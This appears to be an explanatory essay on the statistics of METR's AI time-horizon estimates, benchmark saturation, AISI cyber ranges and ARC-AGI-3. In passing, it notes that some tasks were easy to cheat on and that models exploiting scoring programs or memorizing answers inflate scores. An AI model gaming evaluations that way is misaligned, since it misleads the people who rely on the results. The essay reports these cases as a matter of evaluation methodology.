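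A flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon to a model near the top of the suite. If a model passes 65% of four-hour tasks, its odds of success on them are 1.86. With a slope of 1, its horizon is 4 × 1.86 ≈ 7.4 hours. With the same pass rate and a slope of 0.6, its horizon is 4 × 1.86^(1/0.6) ≈ 11.2 hours.

Barry tested this on Opus 4.6 by changing its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This altered model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9. The same change did not substantially change any other model's 50% horizon, probably because more long tasks constrain their curves. Removing the SWAA questions moves horizons by less than 10%, so most of the effect probably comes from short HCAST tasks.

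A mistake in METR's software made the problem worse until 3 March 2026. The software maximized ten times the weighted log-likelihood minus β², rather than the likelihood alone. Statisticians use penalties like this, called regularization, to prevent extreme estimates. Here the penalty made every curve slightly too flat by pulling its slope toward zero. When METR removed the penalty's effect, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. For weak models, the mistake had tended to make the 50% horizon too short, because a flatter curve fitted to mostly failed tasks crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake had lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

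### Other curves

Barry then refitted the results in eleven other ways. One version gives all models the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure. Others replace the logistic function with a thicker-tailed one, or minimize squared errors instead of maximizing likelihood. With squared errors, a failure at a predicted 99.9% counts only four times as much as one at 50%. The simplest version uses no formula and averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

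The choice among reasonable methods matters most for Opus 4.6, whose estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's standard fit, these methods lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with actual results on the missing family. The version with a single slope for all models had the lowest error on both measures. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes, on 11 of their 12 scores. METR's suite evidently has too few tasks to estimate each model's slope well, so some of the variation in published slopes is noise. Sharing the slope lowers the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 to a little over eight hours.

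The choice of curve matters less once SIMEX has removed the estimated noise in human times. The table gives 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 on the full suite. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Curve | Before noise correction | After noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
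| Logistic with 99.5% maximum | about 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | about 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

All of these figures lie within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives for the model, though the corrected ones are all in its lower part. When Barry also left out the public tasks, two of the corrected figures fell just below the interval, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes.

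### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Every logistic version above has a further assumption built in, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested it on 26 models with the equation

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − βf(log₂ t)

where a is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. Ability differs from model to model, while β and f are the same for all. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall.

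The fitted f is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. For a model, a 25-minute task is on average barely harder than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took far less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and so cover the same distance on METR's plot.

Where f is flat, a small change in ability also changes the horizon a lot, so horizons in this range are hard to estimate. The new method changed the estimates most for models of the GPT-4 generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

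The spline predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 scores. So did a more elaborate method that also estimates a separate difficulty for each task. Much of the gain comes from six models in the affected range, and for most individual models the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the ability estimates to match METR's axis and plotted them. The rescaled estimates agree almost perfectly with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons are therefore a good guide to the order and spacing of the models by ability, even where they are doubtful as estimates of the length of task a model can do.

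### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than the 50% horizon does. METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa points out that improving on tasks a model passes only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument uses two definitions of the 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model completes 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard.

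A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1.5 on tasks of average difficulty has a typical 80% horizon of 120 × (1/4)^(1/1.5) ≈ 48 minutes. Suppose that at every length, a third of tasks are as hard as average tasks ten times as long, and another third are as easy as average tasks a tenth as long. On 14-minute tasks, the model then passes 99.9% of the easy third, 96% of the middle third and 44% of the hard third. This averages 80%, so its marginal 80% horizon is 14 minutes. The typical and marginal 50% horizons are both two hours, because at that length the extra failures on hard tasks offset the extra successes on easy ones.

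Moss built a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, and assumed that METR was reporting something close to typical horizons. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. Someone deciding whether to delegate an arbitrary task needs the marginal figure, so METR's numbers looked far too optimistic.

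Kwa replied under the post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of about a given length, both hard and easy, and never calculates an average difficulty. Barry agreed that a curve fitted this way becomes flatter to reflect the spread in difficulty. The example supports them, since a logistic curve through the averaged success rates (80% at 14 minutes and 50% at two hours) has a slope of about 0.65 instead of 1.5, and its 80% horizon is the marginal one.

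Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's approach as typical. But he didn't accept that it gives marginal horizons either, because those require explicitly averaging over the differences in difficulty. Barry replied that they probably agreed, and that METR's method was only closer to marginal.

That left the size of the gap unexplained. For a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry had also calculated marginal horizons, using a similar statistical model, and his 80% results for the best AI models were about twice METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had measured the spread in difficulty on all tasks, including those with estimated times. Errors in the estimates would then look like differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon. Barry had handled those tasks separately. Moss found this explanation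 plausible and added that results at 80% depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

METR's 80% horizons are therefore more likely to be too short than ten times too long. Barry's model, the noise correction and the alternative curves mostly support this conclusion, but one analyst, Barry, produced all three.

### Whether success has a half-life

Another dispute concerns what the falling curve reveals about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate is then

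p = (1/2)^(t/h)

and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's reasoning was that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them fails the task.

The formula has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and in Ord's informal comparison it fitted the curves of six models about as well. The two formulas give very different horizons at high success rates. For the hypothetical model with a 12-hour horizon, this formula gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of ten minutes. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 1.2 hours and 20 seconds.

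Later data didn't support a constant failure rate. According to Zhao, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, p = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ = 1 means a constant failure rate and κ below 1 means a falling one. The best models had κ between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans about 0.37. Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

Zhao proves that the success curve can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and half have a half-life of one hour, with a constant failure rate in each. The average success rate is 72% at one hour and 56% at two hours, whereas a single constant rate that matched the first figure would give 51% at two hours. The overall failure rate seems to fall only because the harder tasks make up a shrinking share of the attempts that haven't yet failed. Ord had raised this possibility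 in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided that a falling rate doesn't fall too steeply.

Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. If every task has a constant failure rate, and the mix of difficulties is the same at all lengths, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. If the failure rate rises during a task, both one-hour runs succeed more often than the two-hour run does. This comparison assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. Zhao tested this assumption on the open model Qwen3-8B with chains of simple arithmetic steps. The model completed the first 24 steps correctly in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task had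 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

Zhao also applied the comparison to METR's published runs and found no evidence of falling failure rates. If the openings of long and short tasks are equally hard, the 95% intervals indicated a rising rate for nine of ten frontier models on the TH1.1 tasks. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, the intervals did not indicate a rising rate for any of the ten.

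## Saturation: how a task suite stops telling strong models apart

According to METR, only six of the 34 public tasks in TH1.1 left Claude Opus 4.6 any room to improve on its predecessor, and it passed five of them in most or all of its runs. A much stronger model could score only slightly higher on these 34 tasks, by avoiding a few stray failures and perhaps passing the one task that Opus 4.6 failed.

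A discriminating task is one that some of the compared models usually solve and others usually fail. A suite is saturated when it has too few discriminating tasks left to tell the strongest models apart. Saturation therefore depends on which models are being compared. TH1.1, for example, still easily separates GPT-4 from o3. Saturation doesn't require a score of 100%. A suite can't rank the two best models if they pass the same 85% of its tasks and fail the rest.

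### Other reasons for a flat or inflated score

Scores also stop rising when models stop improving, but then they would level off on harder tests too, including those with plenty of unsolved tasks. That didn't happen after TH1.1. Once METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, was available, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were still improving rapidly.

Broken or mislabelled tasks also limit how high a model can score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences within that range could be noise.

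The damage is worse when nobody knows how many tasks are faulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* tried to convert scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, into time horizons, but never published the results because the test's true maximum is unknown and the horizons "could really be anything". Suppose a model scores 93.9%. If every task is sound, its odds of success are about 15 to 1. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, it passes 98.8% of the others, and its odds on those are about 85 to 1. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 17 times as long in the second case as in the first.

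METR's suites have had faulty tasks too. When METR replaced TH1, it removed 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the tasks were easy to cheat on. When every model scores 0% on a task, the score alone doesn't show whether the task is very hard or broken.

Training on the tasks or exploiting the scoring program can also make a suite uninformative. This is more serious than saturation, where a high score still shows that a model can do at least what the suite tests. If a model has memorized the answers, its score doesn't show even that, and may fall sharply on new tasks of the same length.

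### What happens when the suite runs out of long tasks

As a model improves, it passes the shorter tasks almost every time, so they provide almost no information about its horizon. A task it passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. In a suite with tasks of every length, longer tasks would provide that information instead, but the longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. Lee describes one of these, which is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot can follow curved paths quickly even though its wheels slip.

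At 30 hours, where the suite ends, the hypothetical model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has odds of (12/30)^0.6 ≈ 0.58 of passing a task, or a 37% chance. Its success rate would not fall to 10% until tasks took about 467 hours, or nearly twelve 40-hour weeks. METR has no data beyond 30 hours, so the fit extrapolates that part of the curve from results on shorter tasks.

This extrapolation depends on the slope, and the precision formula given earlier treated the slope as known. When the fit has to estimate it as well, the formula becomes

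SE(ln h)² ≈ (1/β²)(1/W + d²/V)

Here p is the model's chance of passing a task, W is Σp(1 − p), m is the average of ln t weighted by p(1 − p), d is the distance between ln h and m, and V is the sum of (ln t − m)² over the tasks, with the same weights. The second term is the uncertainty that extrapolating adds. It is small when the horizon lies in the middle of the informative tasks and grows with the square of d as the horizon moves past them.

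The table applies this to a simplified TH1.1, with ten independent task families for every 2.72-fold increase in length, spread evenly from one minute to 30 hours. All four models have a slope of 0.6. The last two columns give the factor by which a 95% interval extends in each direction.

| True horizon | Success at 30 hours | Typical length of informative tasks | Factor, slope known | Factor, slope estimated |
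|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16% | 1.2 hours | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 hours | 37% | 2.6 hours | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 48 hours | 57% | 3.9 hours | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| 200 hours | 76% | 5.0 hours | 5.1 | about 70 |

If METR knew the slope, the suite would remain useful for some time after models had passed its longest tasks, but having to estimate the slope makes the uncertainty grow much faster. The approximation is reasonable for Opus 4.6, whose published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is as wide as a factor of 3.5 in each direction. At greater lengths it understates the uncertainty, because it assumes evenly spaced tasks. Even spacing would put about 14 tasks at 16 hours or more, but TH1.1 has five.

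### Why the upper end moves most

The table's factors are the same in both directions, but real intervals near the ceiling stretch much further upward. Suppose METR knows from plenty of data that a model passes 66% of four-hour tasks, which makes its odds 1.93. Its horizon is then

h = 4 × 1.93^(1/β)

With β = 0.6, the horizon is 12 hours. If the true slope is 0.8, the horizon is 9.1 hours, and if it is 0.4, the horizon is 20.8 hours. An error of 0.2 in the slope can therefore mean a horizon about three hours shorter or nearly nine hours longer. A slope of 0.2 gives 108 hours. No downward-sloping curve can give less than four hours, because the model passes more than half of the four-hour tasks. The data therefore limit the lower end of the interval, while the upper end depends on how flat a curve is consistent with the data.

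As the slope approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit. A redrawn dataset with no failures would have no best estimate, because the likelihood would keep rising as h increased. If more than 2.5% of redraws gave no finite horizon, the 95% interval would have no upper end.

Flexible curves run into this problem sooner than the logistic curve does. Barry tried to correct Opus 4.6's horizon for noise in the human times using LOESS, which fits a separate line to each stretch of the data. The METR note leaves that method's 50% horizon blank because some of the fitted curves never fell to 50%. A logistic curve that slopes downward always reaches 50%, even if METR has no tasks of that length. It can therefore give a horizon of 60 or 100 hours from a suite whose longest tasks take 30, and readers can't tell from the number alone that it was extrapolated.

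### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

The problem was already visible in December 2025, when METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The estimate's upper end was about 20 hours, and METR's staff said they would be surprised by a true horizon that long. They based that partly on working with the model, so they were relying on outside evidence for an upper limit that the suite couldn't provide.

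TH1.1 brought the upper end down in late January 2026. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, and the interval grew again.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20.4 hours | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 | 2.3 |
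| Mythos Preview (early version), TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | at most 3.4 | at least 1.9 |

METR's first figure for Opus 4.6, published on 20 February, was about 14.5 hours. It fell to 12 on 3 March, when METR corrected the mistake in its fitting software. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. This is plausible, because in the simplified suite one extra pass on a 20-hour task raises the 12-hour model's horizon by 39% (18% if the slope is fixed), and a 39% increase would take 14.5 hours to 20. Becker also said, in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, that METR was growing nervous about the measurements it was publishing.

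METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice to its plot that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. It gives no precise estimates above that level because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

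The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, which is odd for a stronger model on the same suite. The reason may be that its curve is steeper. The technology newsletter Every reports that Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its slope is about 0.85, against 0.6 for Opus 4.6. A steeper curve falls to 50% sooner, which makes very long horizons less plausible. But METR has hardly any more evidence about 40-hour tasks for Mythos Preview than it had for Opus 4.6. The narrower interval depends on the assumption that the curve keeps falling as steeply beyond the longest task as it does within the suite.

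The result also applies only to the version that METR tested. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic announced a later version on 7 April and the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. METR's figure may therefore understate the time horizon of the later version, which is the one most people mean by the name.

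### Treating the result as a censored measurement

A censored measurement shows only that the true value lies above some limit. If a bathroom scale stops at 150 kilograms and the needle is at the end, the person on it weighs at least 150 kilograms. A saturated suite has no such sharp limit, because its precision fades gradually and METR chose the 16-hour threshold by judgement. But a result from it is similarly strong evidence against low values and only weak evidence against high ones.

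The table shows how weakly, using three hypothetical models that all pass 89% of one-hour tasks. Its last column treats the 26 TH1.1 tasks between 8 and 16 hours as 12-hour tasks and the five longest as 20-hour tasks.

| Horizon | Slope | Success at 4 hours | Success at 12 hours | Success at 20 hours | Expected passes on 31 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.3 | 57% | 24% | 14% | 7 |
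| 20 hours | 0.7 | 76% | 59% | 50% | 18 |
| 100 hours | 0.45 | 81% | 72% | 67% | 22 |

Suppose METR tests a new model and it passes 20 of the 31 tasks. This result practically rules out the 5-hour curve. The 20-hour and 100-hour curves predict 18 and 22 passes, and chance typically shifts the count by nearly three even if all the tasks are independent, so 20 passes is about equally likely under both. Bayes' rule multiplies a forecaster's prior odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods, which is about 1. A forecaster who considered 20 hours three times as likely as 100 before the test should therefore still do so afterwards, and one who held the opposite view has no reason to change it either.

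Forecasters disagreed about Mythos Preview's time horizon, and METR's result didn't settle the disagreement. Before METR published its result, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared aggregate benchmark scores with time horizons for 19 models and predicted 16 hours. A prediction based on another capability index, the AECI, was 40.3 hours for the version announced in April. Both predictions lie inside METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16-hour prediction's agreement with METR's estimate is therefore weak evidence for Donahue's method, and the 40.3-hour prediction isn't a failed one, even ignoring the difference between versions.

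*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues from different evidence that the horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Unlike nearly all the tasks in TH1.1, these are long enough to be informative, but there are only three. Two passes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 9% to 99%, and Anthropic's tasks may differ from METR's in ways that affect a model's performance.

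Other task suites also give imprecise estimates when a model scores near their ceilings. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. It reports a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, a range this wide because Astra nearly saturates the tasks.

### Lower bounds

A lower bound is the safest conclusion to draw from a saturated suite, but a bound on the best estimate can be mistaken for the lower end of the confidence interval. METR's best estimate for Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours" because METR doesn't give exact figures above that point. The 95% confidence interval begins at 8.5 hours, so a horizon of 10 hours is compatible with the results.

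Errors in the human times could change even the lower end of 8.5 hours. If Barry's noise correction were as large for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, the lower end would fall to 5.4 hours, though counting failed baselines would raise it again. Someone who needs a cautious figure could reasonably omit the 16-hour figure and say that the model can do at least half of METR-style software tasks that take a newcomer a working day.

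The lower end of a model's confidence interval is enough for some decisions. A company that wants to know whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview can handle four-hour tasks half the time can answer that regardless of the upper end.

### Rankings

Ranking two models takes less information than measuring the gap between them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that TH1.1 could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best ones publicly known in May 2026. It may not be able to detect smaller leads.

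In the suite, Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 passed 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. Suppose a new model performs exactly like Opus 4.6 except that it also passes the other five. If the two models were equally good, each task on which they differed would be as likely to favor one as the other. The chance that all five would favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. Passing every long software task that Opus 4.6 never passed would therefore fall just short of the usual 5% standard for significance on this simple test. The new model could also pass more often on the ten tasks where Opus 4.6 was inconsistent, which would give a real comparison slightly more evidence.

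Rankings are more reliable at a success rate where the suite still has plenty of suitable tasks. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is about three hours, well within the range of TH1.1, and that of Opus 4.6 is a little under 1 hour 12 minutes. Every describes the Mythos Preview figure as a significant step up from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the other models METR had measured. An 80% horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve, but METR uses the same kind of curve for every model. The lead at 80% is better evidence than the difference between 12 hours and "at least 16" that Mythos Preview is the stronger model.

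### Jumps, speed-ups and stalls

Before the March correction, METR's estimates of the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 320 minutes and about 14.5 hours, a ratio of 2.7. The widths of the two TH1.1 intervals correspond to standard errors of about 0.37 and 0.64 in ln h. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the log of the ratio has a standard error of about 0.52, and the ratio's 95% interval runs from roughly 1.0 to 7.5. Opus 4.6's horizon could be barely longer than Opus 4.5's or seven times as long. Becker's single task alone would have changed the ratio to 1.5 or 3.75.

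The size of the jump is even less certain for Mythos Preview. Commenters under *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* discussed a calculation from SWE-bench Verified that implied a horizon 5.7 times as long as that of Opus 4.6. That would be a doubling every 24 days over the 61 days between the two announcements. METR's estimates imply a ratio of at least 1.3, with no stated maximum. These figures differ partly because the tests used different versions of the model, but mostly because both tests were close to their ceilings.

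Claims about acceleration also require comparing a jump with the one that the existing trend would have produced. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that period, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 1.28 if the doubling time was seven months, or 1.54 if it was four months. The interval from 1.0 to 7.5 includes both factors. The point for Opus 4.6 lay above the earlier trend line, but as Lee says, the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. Becker told Sky News that progress was accelerating, and he may well be right, but this pair of estimates can't establish it.

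A saturated suite can just as easily make progress appear to stall. Suppose horizons quadruple twice, once from 2 to 8 hours and later from 50 to 200. If the 162 tasks outside SWAA were evenly spaced and the slope stayed at 0.6, the first increase would add about 22 passes and the second about 10. A chart of raw scores would show progress slowing by more than half, although the horizon grew by the same factor both times. METR's plot avoids that distortion by converting scores into time, but it has no exact values to plot above 16 hours. In May 2026 it also had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. If the TH1.1 plot had stopped there, with its last point near 16 hours, models could have kept doubling their horizons every few months without the plot showing it.

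## Ceilings in other tests of autonomous capability

METR's suite was not the only one to run short of hard tasks in 2026. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and rated saturation as high or very high in 29 of them. Their index compares the best model on a benchmark's leaderboard with the fifth best:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

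Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 86%, S is 0.86, which is high, when the test counts as 20 questions, but 0.05 when it counts as 400. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands, but the order of the benchmarks changed little, so their ranking is more reliable than their count. The index also doesn't account for how close the scores are to the maximum, so five models all scoring about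 30% look as saturated as five at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation and concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the difference between age groups was modest and not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of questions. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

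### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not complete it in any attempt.

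Three completions against none is weak evidence of a difference, since two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in five. The number of steps completed is more informative. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so the range could be used to compare models that almost never reached the end. AISI warned in the same report that ranges without defenses would soon be so easy that they could not discriminate between the most capable models.

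AISI also calculates 80% horizons from a suite of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 passed five on every attempt. On their own, six passes on six independent tasks are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 54% to 100% on tasks of that length. They provide no information about longer tasks, and the confidence intervals for both models' horizons have very high upper ends.

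Those runs had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million on its ranges. Without the 2.5 million limit, models pass so many of the short tasks that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The limit keeps the suite usable for comparing models, but the results understate what the models can do.

Saturated tests had already led to one mistaken comparison, between GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The two models looked similar on those benchmarks, but newer, harder ones showed a large gap. AISI's ranges also separated the models to some extent. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and finished a second range,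 Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

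GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate on this network at 74% or more, with 95% confidence. These runs all repeat a single task, so more of them would not help predict how the model would do on a different network. The completion rates also cannot be used to rank the two Astra models, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

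The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that went from almost impossible to nearly solved in eight months. The player sees a grid of colored cells and has a handful of possible moves, but gets no instructions and must work out each game's goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. It also describes the benchmark as the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence that the Foundation knew of.

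The scoring rule gives weak performances very low scores. For each level that a model completes, its score is (h/a)², where a is the number of moves it made and h is the number a fairly efficient person needed. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Later levels also count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, in twice the human number of moves, would score 1.7%. The best model at launch scored less than a third of that.

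The rule also caps scores at human efficiency. A model can earn a small bonus for using fewer moves than the human figure on one level, but it can only offset inefficiency on other levels of the same game. If one model completes every level in the human number of moves and another needs only half as many, both score 100%.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Astra could have scored 70.3% by completing every level with 19% more moves than the human baseline. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Changing the setup therefore raised Astra's score by more than three times the gap between the two models on the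 standard setup.

The Foundation had seen larger effects of this kind before launch. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The researchers had designed the scaffold around a few of the public games, and the Foundation concluded that specially engineered scaffolds are a poor way to measure general progress. It tries to exclude such preparation from its official leaderboard. By that standard, Astra's 70.3% is a fairer measure of how well it handles an unfamiliar game than the 100% it scored with an adapted setup.

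### How long a test stays useful

The Foundation chose games for ARC-AGI-3 that are easy for people. At least two of ten members of the public had to complete each game on first sight, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. The later levels are harder than the early ones, but nothing in the test resembles a week's work. The test therefore had no harder tasks left once models could play such games about as efficiently as people.

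The success-curve formula shows roughly how much the spread of difficulty matters. Suppose that all the tasks in a test are equally hard for AI models, and that a model's odds of passing one rise with the square of its time horizon (a slope of 2). METR's slopes are lower partly because its curves average over tasks of very different difficulty. To go from a 10% score to a 90% score, a model's odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, or 81-fold. That takes a ninefold increase in the horizon, or a little over three doublings. If horizons double every four months, models cross the test's whole useful range in about 13 months. A developer that releases a model every two and a half months would then have about five scores from which to estimate a trend.

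Now suppose task difficulty is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a thousandfold range. Going from 10% to 90% then requires a 340-fold increase in the horizon, or more than eight doublings. That would take nearly three years, long enough for about 13 releases.

The wider test remains useful for longer but is less precise, because fewer of its tasks are close to any one model's level. With 60 independent tasks, the standard error of ln h is 0.13 for the narrow test at its best and 0.24 for the wide one. The narrow test is more precise while models score between roughly 8% and 92%, but quickly becomes useless outside that range. The narrow test suits someone who wants to know when models reach a particular level and cares little about how fast they are approaching it.

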